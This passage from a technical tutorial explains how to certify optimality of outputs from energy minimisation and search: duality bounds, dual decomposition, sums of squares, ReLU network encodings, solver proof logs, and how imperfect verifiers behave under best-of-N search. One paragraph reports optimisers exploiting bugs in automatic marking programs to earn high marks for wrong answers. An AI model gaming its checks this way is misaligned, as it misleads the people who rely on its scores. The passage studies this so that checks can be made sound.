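| 10 | 19.5 | 19 | A and B, worth 17 |

At a capacity of 9, the bound proves that 17 is the best possible value only because all values are whole numbers, so anything worth more than 17 would be worth at least 18, which the bound rules out. At a capacity of 10, the bound is still 2 too high after rounding, and changing the penalty μ on weight doesn't improve it. The bound is 23 − 2μ for μ below 1.75, 16 + 2μ from 1.75 to 2, and 10μ beyond 2, so it is never below 19.5. It can't go lower because the relaxed answer with all of A, all of C and half of B weighs exactly 10 and is worth 19.5, and a penalty on weight can't rule that answer out.

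The auditor can finish the proof by splitting the selections into four cases.

| Case | Why nothing in it is worth more than 17 |
|---|---|
| A left out | B and C are worth 13 together |
| A taken, B left out | A and C are worth 16 together |
| A and B taken, C left out | They are worth exactly 17 |
| All three taken | They weigh 12 and don't fit |

Every selection belongs to one of these cases, so A and B is the best selection. Branch and bound, the method SCIP uses, automates this kind of proof by splitting the problem into cases and computing a bound for each.

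### Energies that are sums of local terms

Many energies are sums of terms that each involve only a few variables, such as the conflicts in a graph colouring. Researchers call these models graphical models. Adding up the minimum of each term gives a quick lower bound, but it is often too low because different terms may need different values for the same variable. In the ring of five points, any single line can avoid a conflict, so this bound is 0, but the best colouring has energy 1.

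Dual decomposition raises the bound by putting a price on disagreement. Suppose the energy is E₁(y) + E₂(y), and each part is easy to minimise alone. The method gives each part its own copy of the answer, y and z, and computes

D(u) = min_y [E₁(y) + u·y] + min_z [E₂(z) − u·z],

where u holds one price, positive or negative, for each entry of the answer. For a real answer, y and z are equal and the prices cancel, so D(u) is a lower bound for any u. If the two minimisations return the same answer, its energy equals D(u) and it is the best.

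Rush, Sontag and colleagues, in *On Dual Decomposition and Linear Programming Relaxations for Natural Language Processing*, applied this to grammar. One of their tasks combines a parser, which finds the structure of a sentence, with a tagger, which labels each word as a noun, verb and so on. Suppose the two models score a single word like this:

| Label | Parser's energy | Tagger's energy | Total |
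|---|---|---|---|
| Noun | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Verb | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Without adjustments, the parser's minimum is "verb" and the tagger's is "noun", and the bound is 0. Suppose we add 3 to the parser's energy for "verb" and subtract 3 from the tagger's. The parser's energies become 2 for "noun" and 3 for "verb", the tagger's become 0 and 2, and both minima are at "noun". The bound is now 2 + 0 = 2, which equals the real energy of "noun" and proves that it is the best label. The algorithm finds such adjustments by starting at zero and, after each round, changing them wherever the two answers differ. A checker needs only the final adjustments, which it uses to solve the two easy problems once more.

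Rush and colleagues measured how often the bound was tight on 2,416 sentences of newspaper text. When they combined two parsers, the two answers agreed within 50 rounds for 2,407 sentences (99.6%), each with a proof of optimality. For the parser and the tagger, the answers agreed for 98.9% of sentences. In both experiments, more than 90% of the sentences needed ten rounds or fewer.

About 9% of the phrases in the combined parsers' outputs were still wrong. The proofs show only that no other parse scores better under the two models, which are imperfect. The accuracy score, which combines precision and recall, was 90.7% with up to 50 rounds and 90.63% with five, although fewer outputs had a proof with five.

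For some sentences, no choice of Lagrange multipliers makes the bound equal the best answer's score, because even the tightest bound is the value of a relaxation that allows mixtures of answers. In an example from Rush and colleagues, the tagger's solution is an equal mixture of the label sequences A A A and A B B, and the parser's is an equal mixture of A A B and A B A. The two mixtures agree on each word, since the first word is always A and the second and third are each A half of the time, but they have no sequence in common. *Partial Optimality of Dual Decomposition for MAP Inference in Pairwise MRFs* (2017) finds that part of the solution can still be optimal in such cases.

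### Closing the gap with larger pieces

The ring of five points shows how to tighten a bound of this kind. If the pieces are single lines, every point can be half red and half green in the relaxation, which makes every line's energy 0. Larger pieces rule this out. Number the points 1 to 5 and cut the ring into three pieces:

- The first piece has the lines 1–2 and 2–3. If points 1 and 3 have the same colour, point 2 can avoid both conflicts. If they differ, there is exactly one conflict.
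- The middle piece has the line 3–4.
- The last piece has the lines 4–5 and 5–1 and works like the first, with points 4 and 1 at its ends.

We can now move energy between the pieces without changing the total energy of any colouring. When points 1 and 3 differ, we subtract 1 from the first piece and add 1 to the middle one. When points 1 and 4 differ, we do the same with the last piece. The first and last pieces still have a minimum of 0. The middle piece now has an energy of 1 if points 3 and 4 match, plus 1 for each of them that differs from point 1. This energy is at least 1 if points 3 and 4 match, and exactly 1 if they don't, because then exactly one of them differs from point 1. The middle piece therefore has a minimum of 1, which proves that every colouring of the ring has a conflict.

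*Tightening LP Relaxations for MAP using Message Passing* (Sontag, Meltzer and colleagues, 2012) used groups of three variables in this way on 97 protein-design problems. The task is to choose the amino acids and side-chain positions that minimise an approximate energy for a given protein shape. An earlier study that used only pairs had found the lowest-energy design for just 2 of the 97. Adding a few groups at a time, choosing those certain to improve the bound, solved 96 of the problems to within a gap of 0.0001.

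These proofs took a lot of time and memory. Each variable has about 100 possible values, so a single group of three has about a million combinations. The solved problems needed a median of 145 groups and took 9.7 hours on average, and the slowest took 11 days. On the last problem the computer ran out of memory.

Weak duality holds for any prices, so even an untrusted neural network can supply them, and poor prices loosen the bound without making it false. *Neural Dual Bounds* (2026) trains networks to propose starting values for such bounds, in a form that keeps every bound valid. In its tests on one probabilistic model, the network's bound was tighter than a standard method's in 94% of the instances in one group and in none of the instances in another.

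The same idea works for problems with several constraints. *Scaling Decision-Focused Learning to Large Problems with Lagrangian Decomposition* (2026) describes how to give each constraint its own copy of the answer and weight the differences between copies with Lagrange multipliers, so that each subproblem has only one constraint.

### Sums of squares

For an energy that is a polynomial, a sum of squares can serve as the certificate. Multiplied out, the double-well energy is

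E(y) = y⁴ − 1.9y² − 0.2y + 1.1.

In this form, its lowest value is hard to see. A certificate for the bound of zero is the pair of squares from the original formula:

E(y) = (y² − 1)² + 0.1(y − 1)².

The checker expands the squares and compares five coefficients, including the y³ coefficient, which is zero. If they match, the bound holds, and the failed descent's output, whose energy is 0.390, is at most 0.390 above the minimum.

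If the squares aren't known in advance, a program can search for them. To test a bound γ, it looks for squares that add up to E(y) − γ. This search is a convex problem even though E is not convex. The sum it finds usually differs slightly from E(y) − γ. If each of the five coefficients matches to within 10⁻⁶ and y lies between −2 and 2, the mismatch can change the energy by at most (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16) × 10⁻⁶ = 0.000031. The checker lowers the bound by that amount to make the proof valid.

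Every polynomial in one variable that is never negative is a sum of squares. With more variables this can fail. A well-known exception, due to Theodore Motzkin, is

x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1,

which is never negative but isn't a sum of squares. Multiplying it by x² + y² + 1 gives a polynomial that is one, so a certificate still exists, at a higher degree. Higher degrees make the search much larger, which limits the method to fairly small problems or ones with a special structure.

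### Bounding the energy of a neural network

Many neural networks are built from units that compute h = max(0, a), where a is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs plus a constant. Engineers call this function a ReLU. Its graph consists of two straight lines, so a yes-or-no variable z can record which of them applies. If a always lies between a negative number L and a positive number U, the unit is equivalent to four linear constraints:

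h ≥ a,  h ≥ 0,  h ≤ a − L(1 − z),  h ≤ Uz.

When z is 0, the second and fourth constraints force h to be 0, and the first then requires a ≤ 0. When z is 1, the first and third force h to equal a, and the second requires a ≥ 0. Encoding every unit this way turns the network into a mixed-integer program, a problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Branch and bound can then prove a lower bound on the network's energy.

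A network with two units is enough to show the steps. For y between −2 and 2, let

E(y) = −max(0, y) + 2 max(0, y − 1).

The energy is 0 for negative y, falls to −1 at y = 1, and rises back to 0 at y = 2. A descent that starts at y = −1 never moves, because the slope there is zero. To bound the energy, the solver first lets each unit's z take any value between 0 and 1. For the first unit, L = −2 and U = 2, so the constraints allow h to be as large as (y + 2)/2. The lowest relaxed energy, −1.5 at y = 1, is the first bound.

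The solver then splits on the first unit. If its z is 0, then y ≤ 0 and the energy is at least 0. If its z is 1, then y ≥ 0 and the unit's value is exactly y, so the energy is at least −1. Together, the two cases prove that the energy is at least −1, which is the energy of the output y = 1.

The limits L and U affect both how useful the bound is and whether it is valid. A program can calculate them layer by layer from the ranges of the inputs, by combining each weight with whichever end of its input's range gives the smallest result for L or the largest for U. Limits of −100 and 100 for the first unit would give a first bound of −50.5 instead of −1.5, which is valid but too loose to be useful. Limits that are too narrow can produce a false result. With U = 0.5, the constraints exclude every y above 0.5, and the solver would wrongly report −0.5 as the proven minimum. An independent checker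 therefore has to recompute the limits from the trained weights. Because z is also a switch, the problem with switches that are almost off applies here too.

An auditor should also be wary of percentage gaps. If an output's learned energy is −17 and the lower bound is −19, the gap of 2 is about 12% of the output's energy. Adding 1,000 to every energy doesn't change which output is best, but the same gap becomes 2/983, or about 0.2%. Most learned energies have an arbitrary zero point, so only the absolute gap is meaningful for them.

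### EnerGNN and the real objective

*EnerGNN* (Triantafyllou and Papathanasiou, 2026) builds a learned energy for this kind of exact minimisation. A large network runs once per problem and turns the problem's description into fixed numbers. A small ReLU network, with 32 units in the main experiments, uses those numbers to assign an energy to each candidate. The mixed-integer program contains only the small network and the hard constraints, which the solver enforces separately from the energy.

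They trained one model for each of three problems, using 800 examples with candidates of known quality:

- **Quadratic knapsack.** This is a packing problem with 150 items, in which some pairs of items gain or lose value when taken together.
- **Cell-therapy supply chain.** The model chooses which of 16 possible factories to open, and a conventional solver then schedules the patients' treatments.
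- **Combinatorial auction.** The model chooses among 175 bids for bundles of goods, and no item can go to two bidders.

Triantafyllou and Papathanasiou then tested each model on 100 new instances and compared the outputs with the true optima, which they found by solving the original problems with Gurobi.

| Problem | Feasible outputs | Mean gap to the true optimum | Within 1% of it | Time with EnerGNN | Time to solve the original |
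|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic knapsack | 100% | 0.31% | 99% | 3.56 s | 525 s |
| Supply chain | 100% | 0.05% | 100% | 214 s | 3,729 s |
| Auction | 100% | 0.53% | 77% | 8.62 s | 0.14 s |

These are good results, especially for the supply chain. The times leave out the one-off time spent preparing training examples and training. Faster solving makes up for this after about 125 knapsack or 130 supply-chain instances. For the auction, the method never makes up this time, because Gurobi solves the original problem faster.

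Minimising the learned energy exactly proves only that no feasible candidate has a lower learned energy. The real objective may rank the candidates differently, as the gaps show. On the knapsack problem, only 4% of the outputs were the best under the real objective. Suppose a learned energy for the three-item problem assigns −16.2 to the selection of B and C, −15.9 to A and C, and higher energies to all other feasible selections. A solver can prove that B and C has the lowest learned energy, but its real value is 3 less than that of A and C.

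When Triantafyllou and Papathanasiou replaced the small ReLU network with a linear formula and had the solver minimise that, every knapsack output was still feasible, but the mean gap rose from 0.31% to 26.87%. A linear formula gives each item a fixed contribution, so it can't represent two items being worth more together, whereas a ReLU unit can because y₁y₂ equals max(0, y₁ + y₂ − 1) for yes-or-no variables. On the auction, where the real objective is linear, the linear formula did better than the network, with a mean gap of 0.20%.

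The learned energy became less reliable on problems unlike those in training. Without retraining, the supply-chain model had a mean gap of 1.23% when it chose among 20 factories instead of 16, and only 49% of its outputs were within 1% of the optimum. With 12 factories, the mean gap was 0.98%. New constraints had mixed effects. The mean gap stayed at or below 0.45% when the experimenters closed one, two or three of the factories that the best plan used, but it reached 4.83% when they forced two particular factories open and two others closed. All the outputs in these tests were feasible, so a feasibility check would not have detected the larger gaps.

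When the solver is given the hard constraints, the energy also doesn't have to represent them. In one test on the auction with the linear formula, Triantafyllou and Papathanasiou trained the energy to be higher for every infeasible candidate than for any feasible one. The mean gap rose from 0.20% to 3.96%.

The method depends on keeping the ReLU network small. On the knapsack problem, a network with one layer of 16 units took 1.07 seconds to minimise and left a mean gap of 0.47%, while one with two layers of 64 units took 186 seconds and left a mean gap of 0.37%. Most learned energies use far larger networks, and these results don't suggest that branch and bound could minimise them.

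Triantafyllou and Papathanasiou say that their inference is exact only for the learned energy, not for the real objective. An auditor who wants a proof about the real objective has to bound it directly, which is possible for all three problems because each objective has an explicit formula. The auditor computes the real objective value of EnerGNN's output and compares it with a bound from weak duality or a conventional solver. If the real objective has no formula, as when the goal is a natural-looking image, the auditor can prove optimality only for the learned energy.

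### Keeping rounding errors out of a bound

In these experiments, the evidence that an output is optimal is the solver's own report, and solvers make mistakes. *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (2025) checked the logs of another system and found that Gurobi had wrongly reported an optimum nine times, on four instances. An exact version of SCIP produced four wrong results, so exact arithmetic alone doesn't prevent errors.

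A tiny rounding error can invalidate a bound. In the packing problem with a capacity of 8, suppose rounding turns the bound of 16 on the value into 15.9999999. Values are whole numbers, so the program rounds the bound down to 15 and wrongly rules out packing A and C, which are worth 16 together. *Safe bounds in linear and mixed-integer linear programming* (Neumaier and Shcherbina, 2004) gives an example with small whole numbers on which many leading solvers of the time failed.

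Their remedy uses the fact that any price gives a valid bound, so the solver's price can be inexact. With a price of 1.7499 instead of 1.75, the bound on the value is 16.0004, which still rounds down to 16. When the program computes the bound from the price, it must always round upwards for an upper bound on value, or downwards for a lower bound on energy. This takes far less computation than solving the problem in exact arithmetic.

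The remedy requires a limit on every variable. Suppose the hiker could take any number of copies of each item. A price of 2 still proves a bound of 16, because no item has any value left over. A price of 1.9999 leaves 0.0005 of value over for each copy of A, so the bound is infinite when copies are unlimited. With a limit of ten copies per item, the bound is 16.0072. *Valid Linear Programming Bounds for Exact Mixed-Integer Programming* presents another remedy, which corrects the approximate prices until they are exactly valid. In the example, this would mean raising the price from 1.9999 to 2.

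### Proof logs

Safe rounding guarantees a single bound, but a proof by branch and bound may combine millions of them. The solver can write each step to a log for a separate program to check. *Verifying Integer Programming Results* (Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy, 2016) introduces VIPR, a format for such logs that lists statements and gives a reason for each. The packing problem with a capacity of 10 needs only three statements. As before, y_A, y_B and y_C are 1 for items in the bag and 0 for the others.

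| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | y_A + y_B + y_C ≤ 2.6 | 0.2 × capacity rule + 0.2 × (y_B ≤ 1) + 0.4 × (y_C ≤ 1) |
| 2 | y_A + y_B + y_C ≤ 2 | Round line 1 down, since the left side is a whole number |
| 3 | 10y_A + 7y_B + 6y_C ≤ 17 | 6 × line 2 + 4 × (y_A ≤ 1) + 1 × (y_B ≤ 1) |

The capacity rule is 5y_A + 4y_B + 3y_C ≤ 10. The checker multiplies and adds the inequalities in exact fractions, and the check doesn't depend on how the multipliers were found. This proof doesn't need the four cases, because rounding in line 2 rules out taking all three items.

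For proofs that need cases, VIPR has two more rules. One introduces an assumption, such as y_A = 0, and the checker records which later lines depend on it. The other, called unsplitting, removes an assumption. If a statement holds both when y_A ≤ 0 and when y_A ≥ 1, it holds for every whole-number value of y_A. Cheung and colleagues kept the rules simple so that people who aren't experts on solvers could write checkers. Hojny and colleagues note that a formally verified checker for the format now exists.

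The logs can be very large. *Solution Space Partitioning for Extremal Set Theory* (2026) used VIPR to prove one case of a conjecture about families of sets. Earlier researchers had solved this case in a single run but noted that its log would exceed a terabyte, which is too much for the checker. The new proof divides the problem into 38 parts, each with its own log. Checking all 38 logs took 1,970 seconds of processor time, and the slowest check took 356 seconds. No log yet covers the division, so a reader still has to confirm separately that the 38 parts cover every possibility.

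VeriPB is a second format, for problems in which every variable is 0 or 1. Several groups have measured its overhead. *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (2025) added logs to a solver for MaxSAT, the problem of setting true-or-false variables to minimize the total weight of the broken clauses. *Certified MaxSAT Preprocessing* (2024) added them to a program that simplifies such problems before a solver starts, and the hitting-set study added them to a solver of a different design.

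| Source | Extra time to write the log | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|
| *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* | 10.7% (median) | 5.9 times the solving time (median) |
| *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* | 19% (median) | 43 times the solving time (median) |
| *Certified MaxSAT Preprocessing* | 46% (geometric mean) | 113 times the simplifying time (geometric mean) |

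*Certifying Pareto-Optimality in Multi-Objective Maximum Satisfiability* (2025) reports similarly slow checking for problems with several goals, on average 10 to 30 times slower than solving. Some slowdowns were also much larger than the medians. For a tenth of the instances, the branch-and-bound solver took more than 4.6 times as long with the log as without it.

Cheung and colleagues wrote that checking a certificate should ideally take fewer resources than solving the problem, and these logs are far from that ideal. But the program the user has to trust is much simpler. Some of the overhead may also be temporary. In the preprocessing study, a formally verified checker was 6.7 times faster than the VeriPB program that prepared the proofs for it, so the bottleneck was the VeriPB program, which its developers can improve.

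VeriPB can also certify steps that VIPR can't. Before solving, a program may discard some feasible answers because equally good or better ones remain. For example, if item D weighs the same as item B but is worth less, the program can rule out taking D without B. *Certifying MIP-based Presolve Reductions for 0-1 Integer Linear Programs* (2024) explains that VIPR allows only reasoning that keeps every feasible answer, so its users have to trust these simplifications. The paper certifies them with VeriPB instead. *PBLean* (2026) brings VeriPB proofs into Lean, a system for checking mathematical proofs by computer. Its developers proved once that their checking program is sound, and Lean runs that program at full speed on each log.

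VIPR is the better fit for an energy like EnerGNN's because the ReLU units' values are fractional. The VIPR log would certify the minimum of the encoded network, but a checker would still have to confirm that the encoding matches the trained weights.

### Why some proofs have to be long

Better software can't guarantee a short proof for every problem. The reason involves two classes of yes-or-no questions. In NP, every "yes" has a short proof that a program can check quickly, and in co-NP, every "no" has one. "Short" means the proof's length grows at most like a fixed power of the size of the problem.

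In the 3-SAT problem, let the energy of a setting of the variables be the number of clauses it breaks. A setting with energy 0 proves that a solution exists. If every setting has an energy of at least 1, there is no solution. If every true claim of this second kind had a short proof, in any format with a fast checker, NP and co-NP would be equal. Most researchers doubt that they are, but nobody has proved that they differ. *A Tutorial on Dual Decomposition for Natural Language Processing* (2014) defines a certificate of optimality as information from which one can construct a proof of optimality in polynomial time. If NP and co-NP differ, some problems have no such certificate. Cheung and colleagues make the same point about integer programs. For linear programs without whole-number rules, a list of multipliers for the constraints is always enough to prove optimality.

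Researchers do know of problems that need very long proofs under particular proof methods. In 1974, Robert Jeroslow described a simple one for branch and bound. Suppose 51 items each weigh 2, and the task is to choose some with a total weight of exactly 51. This is impossible because the total is always even. But a solver that decides one item at a time and relaxes the rest can reach 51 by using a fraction of an item whenever at least 26 items are undecided. It therefore has to decide at least 26 items before it can rule out any case, which makes at least 2²⁶, or about 67 million, cases. With the rounding rule, the proof takes a few lines. Dividing the total weight by 2 gives 25.5 chosen items, and rounding then requires that number to be both at most 25 and at least 26, which is impossible.

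A long log may thus reflect the solver's method more than the problem's difficulty. *PBLean* lists odd-and-even arguments like this one among those that VeriPB's rules handle efficiently. The theory concerns the worst case and is consistent with the short proofs that Rush and colleagues found for nearly all of their sentences.

An auditor can also use the bounds from a solver that runs out of time, because every bound it has proved remains valid. In the packing problem with a capacity of 10, a solver that stopped before splitting into cases would already have shown that no selection is worth more than 19. An auditor checking the selection of A and B, which is worth 17, would then know that no other selection beats it by more than 2.

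## When it still matters how an output was found

A check is sound if it never accepts a false claim. Any claim it accepts about an output is therefore true, even if the search was faulty or found the output by luck. Testing a completed Sudoku against its clues, rows, columns and boxes is sound, so a grid that passes solves the puzzle even if someone filled it in at random. A sound check may reject some true claims, which can discard good outputs but doesn't make the accepted ones less trustworthy.

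Many checks are not sound. Software tests cover only some of the possible inputs, learned energy functions assign too low an energy to some wrong answers, and human reviewers miss errors. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes a way of using language models in economic theory, warns that a verifier's failure to refute a claim does not certify it. When a check is unsound, an auditor also needs to know how many candidates the search tried and what kind they were.

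### How a search multiplies a small error rate

Suppose a check wrongly accepts 0.1% of bad candidates, and a search submits 1,000 bad candidates whose chances of passing are independent. The chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

If a check wrongly accepts 0.1% of bad candidates and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 bad candidates passes is 9.5%. With 10,000, at least one is almost certain to pass. If the errors are not independent, the chance changes, but it can't exceed the number of candidates times the error rate. An error rate of one in a million is therefore enough to keep the total risk at or below 0.1% over 1,000 candidates.

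But the user usually wants to know how likely an accepted output is to be good. That depends on what fraction of the candidates are good. The table assumes a check that accepts every good candidate and 1% of bad ones.

| Good candidates per 10,000 | Good ones accepted | Bad ones accepted | Share of accepted outputs that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 99 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 90 | 92% |
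| 9,000 | 9,000 | 10 | 99.9% |

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, extends this calculation to a search that draws N candidates and submits one at random from those that pass. Let p be the share of candidates that are good, τ the share of good candidates that the check accepts, and f the share of bad candidates that it accepts. The chance of submitting a good answer is

(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N), where a = τp and s = τp + f(1 − p).

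Here s is the chance that a single candidate passes. The first factor, a/s, is the share of passing candidates that are good, and the second is the chance that at least one of the N candidates passes. In the first row of the table, the chance of submitting a good answer is 44% with 100 candidates and 50% with 1,000, and adding more candidates can't raise it further.

The number of tries it took for an output to pass matters because usually nobody knows p for the input at hand, and a long run of rejections is evidence that p is low. If the user knew p, it would be irrelevant whether the output passed on the first try or the thousandth, since a/s does not contain N.

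Suppose half of all puzzles are easy for the search and the rest are too hard. Half of its candidates are correct on an easy puzzle, and none are on a hard one. The check accepts every correct candidate and 0.1% of wrong ones, and the search stops at the first acceptance. If the first candidate passes, it has a 99.7% chance of being correct. That chance falls to 49% if the tenth candidate is the first to pass, and to 0.1% if the twentieth is, because the search would almost certainly have solved an easy puzzle by then.

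In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in mathematics problems. A language model wrote up to eight solutions to each problem, and a program accepted those whose final answer matched the key. The problems fell into three groups, according to how many attempts the model needed to get a solution accepted. Three mathematicians then reread 100 accepted solutions from each group, without knowing which group a solution came from. They judged 28% to be wrong in the group that needed one or two attempts, 35% in the group that needed three or four, and 49% in the group that needed five to eight.

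Some of these solutions probably had the right final answer, because Rao and colleagues also count a lucky guess or unsound reasoning as a failure. The result shows that the number of attempts is evidence about the quality of the solution that passed. It doesn't show that extra attempts make a solution worse, because the groups also differ in difficulty. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) also reports more false positives on harder problems, and a gap between automatic and manual marking that persisted no matter how many solutions the model drew.

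### Choosing from many candidates with an imperfect check

In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) directly measured the damage from grading errors. A small language model answered 512 school mathematics questions 32 times each, and a grader with access to the answer key chose one answer per question. Hou then reversed a fixed share of the grader's verdicts at random.

| Verdicts reversed | Questions answered correctly |
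|---|---|
| None | 77.2% |
| 10% | 53.1% |
| 30% | 28.7% |
| 50% | 21.1% |

Picking an answer without any grader gave 20.9%. A perfect grader gave 77.2%, the share of questions for which at least one of the 32 answers was right. If all questions were equally hard, Iyengar's formula would predict about 70% with a tenth of the grader's verdicts reversed. The real figure is lower because the questions vary in difficulty. On questions the model nearly always got wrong, most of the answers the grader accepted were wrong.

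A grader that checked only whether an answer had the required format scored 21.3%, hardly better than no grader. An answer's format had little to do with whether it was right.

If the search can supply more candidates, a wrong rejection only adds search time, so it does less harm than a wrong acceptance. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) likewise argues that, with many candidates, a verifier can safely miss some correct solutions as long as the ones it accepts are reliable.

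Hou's errors were independent by design, but real checks tend to fail on the same answers. Iyengar analysed the published verdicts of eight language models that had judged answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Replacing a single call to a randomly chosen judge with a majority vote over nine such calls raised the acceptance of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but it also raised the acceptance of wrong ones from 50.7% to 53.4%. But on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, voting cut the acceptance of wrong answers by about a quarter, and with 64 candidates per question it raised the share of correct submissions by 4.8 percentage points.

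The error rate of a check can also depend on which search supplies the candidates. Iyengar compared 17 language models on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, using the original tests as the check and a much larger set of tests as the truth. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the faulty programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o, a much stronger one. An auditor who measured the error rate on Vicuna's programs would badly underestimate it for GPT-4o's.

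A search guided by the check is harder still to allow for. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) studied automatic marking programs and found that their bugs let through recognisable families of wrong answers, not random ones. When an optimiser tried to raise the marks, it used those families to produce answers with high marks and low correctness. The 63% in the first calculation would be far too optimistic for such a search, because its candidates are not typical bad candidates.

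### When the lowest energy comes from a wrong answer

Dai and Du show that choosing the best-scoring of N candidates amounts to sampling from an energy-based model with temperature 1/(N − 1), so a larger N makes the output follow the score more closely, even where the score is wrong. Suppose one response in 10,000 has a flaw that gives it the top score. A single draw has the flaw 0.01% of the time, but the best of 1,000 has it 9.5% of the time.

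A wrong answer can have the lowest energy even if wrong answers have higher energies on average. Suppose half of the candidates are right, with normally distributed energies that have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The energies of the wrong ones are also normally distributed, with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5. With two candidates, the one with the lower energy is right about 65% of the time, and with four, the lowest-energy one is right more than 70% of the time. With 1,000 candidates, the lowest energy in each half is typically about three standard deviations below its mean, which is −3 for the right answers and 1.5 − 4.5 = −3 for the wrong ones. The lowest-energy candidate is then right only about half the time, and with more candidates it is usually wrong.

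In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) analysed this mechanism and looked for it in six reward models, which are networks that score answers. They used 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. Correct responses scored higher on average, but the scores of incorrect ones often varied more. In some cases, accuracy rose and then fell as the number of candidates grew. Yano and colleagues propose a rule that estimates from the scores alone when to stop sampling, and it improved accuracy where further sampling would have reduced it.

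### What one output can't show about probabilities

Some claims are about the distribution an output came from rather than the output itself. A developer might claim that an output has a 90% probability under the model, or that a sampler draws answers in the right proportions. Recomputing the output's energy does not support either claim.

Two energies give the ratio of two probabilities,

p(y₁)/p(y₂) = exp(E(y₂) − E(y₁)),

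but a probability also depends on all the other candidates. Suppose one state has energy 0 and a million states have energy 5. The lowest state is about 148 times as likely as any other single state. Its probability is nevertheless only

1/(1 + 1,000,000 × exp(−5)) ≈ 0.015%.

A correct sampler would return the lowest-energy state only about once in 6,700 draws, so a sampler that keeps returning it may be faulty.

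The packing problem with a capacity of 8 has only six feasible selections, so we can add up exp(−E) for all of them, which gives A and C a probability of 95%. For larger problems, we can't compute this sum, usually written Z.

A single output also can't show that a sampler works properly, just as one roll can't show that a die is fair. The auditor needs many samples and a test that doesn't require the normalizing constant Z.

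### Testing many samples

Stein's method supplies such a test. Let y be a single number that follows the distribution proportional to exp(−E(y)), and let f be any smooth function that doesn't grow too fast. Then the average of

f′(y) − E′(y) f(y)

is zero. The reason is that this expression times exp(−E(y)) is the slope of f(y) exp(−E(y)), a curve that starts and ends at zero, so its rises and falls cancel. The formula uses only the slope of the energy, which doesn't depend on Z.

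For example, let E(y) = y²/2 and f(y) = y. The expression becomes 1 − y², so the squares of the samples should average 1. If they average 1.5, the expression averages −0.5 and the samples are too spread out. A single function f can miss other faults, so *A Kernel Test of Goodness of Fit* (2016) and *A Kernelized Stein Discrepancy for Goodness-of-fit Tests and Model Evaluation* (2016) use the worst result over a large family of functions, a number called the kernel Stein discrepancy. Chance makes this number slightly positive even for a correct sampler. *Probabilistic Inference and Learning with Stein's Method* (2026) explains how to set a threshold by resampling the data, so that a correct sampler fails only, say, 5% of the time.

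Samples can pass the test and still be wrong, because some faults are hard for it to detect. *Using Perturbation to Improve Goodness-of-Fit Tests based on Kernelized Stein Discrepancy* (2023) proves that the test can have low power when the samples cover the right valleys in the wrong proportions. The double-well energy from the first section, multiplied by ten, is an example. Its left valley should hold about 2% of the samples, but it holds about 49% if short runs start at random between −2 and 2 and never cross the ridge. The test can miss this error because the samples are spread correctly within each valley, and the formula depends on the slope at each sample, not on how many samples lie on each side. The paper proposes perturbing both the samples and the target distribution in a way that makes the wrong proportions easier to detect.

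Stating a probability also requires estimating Z, and ordinary sampling tends to underestimate it. Suppose again that a million states have energy 5, but the remaining state now has energy −20. A random sample of a thousand states would almost certainly miss that state and give an estimate of about 6,700 for Z, when the true value is about 485 million.

Bidirectional Monte Carlo, which Roger Grosse, Zoubin Ghahramani and Ryan Adams introduced in 2015, guards against this by estimating Z from two directions:

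- **Forward.** A run starts from a simple distribution and moves to the model's distribution through a series of intermediate ones. It yields a weight whose average is Z, so the weight exceeds 100 times Z at most 1% of the time.
- **Reverse.** A run starts from an exact sample of the model and goes back the other way. It yields a weight whose average is 1/Z, so one divided by this weight falls below a hundredth of Z at most 1% of the time.

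If the two estimates agree, Z lies within a factor of 100 of them with at least 98% confidence. That is a narrow range for a number that may have hundreds of digits. In the example, with no intermediate steps, a reverse run would almost certainly start from the state at −20 and give an estimate of about 5 × 10¹⁴. The gap between this and 6,700 would show that Z was still unknown.

Exact samples are rarely available for real inputs. A model that generates inputs as well as answers can supply one for an input it generated itself, because the answer it generated that input from is an exact sample for it.

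All these tests also depend on how the auditor got the samples. A developer could draw 10,000 samples and hand over the 1,000 that look best. To rule this out, the auditor has to run the sampler or fix the number of runs and their random seeds in advance.

### Is the output the only answer?

Checking that an output is valid doesn't show that it is the only valid one. The usual test is to solve the problem again with a new constraint that excludes the first answer. A second valid answer disproves uniqueness, but if the search finds nothing, proving uniqueness still requires a proof that the new problem has no solution.

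On the four-by-four queens board, for example, a search that excludes the first solution finds the second. An auditor can then exclude both and try each of the four positions for the first queen. None leads to another solution, which proves that there are exactly two.

For a claim to be the only best answer, the second problem needs a lower bound. In the packing problem with a capacity of 8, the constraint

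y_A + y_C − y_B ≤ 1

excludes the selection of A and C and no other. Any remaining selection with A in it can contain only A, because A and B are too heavy together, and it is worth 10. Without A, the most valuable selection is B and C, worth 13. No other feasible selection therefore has an energy below −13, which makes A and C the only best answer, by a margin of 3.

The auditor also has to decide what counts as a different answer. Swapping red and green in a valid colouring gives another valid colouring, but for many purposes the two are the same. If the auditor treats them as the same, the new constraint has to exclude both.

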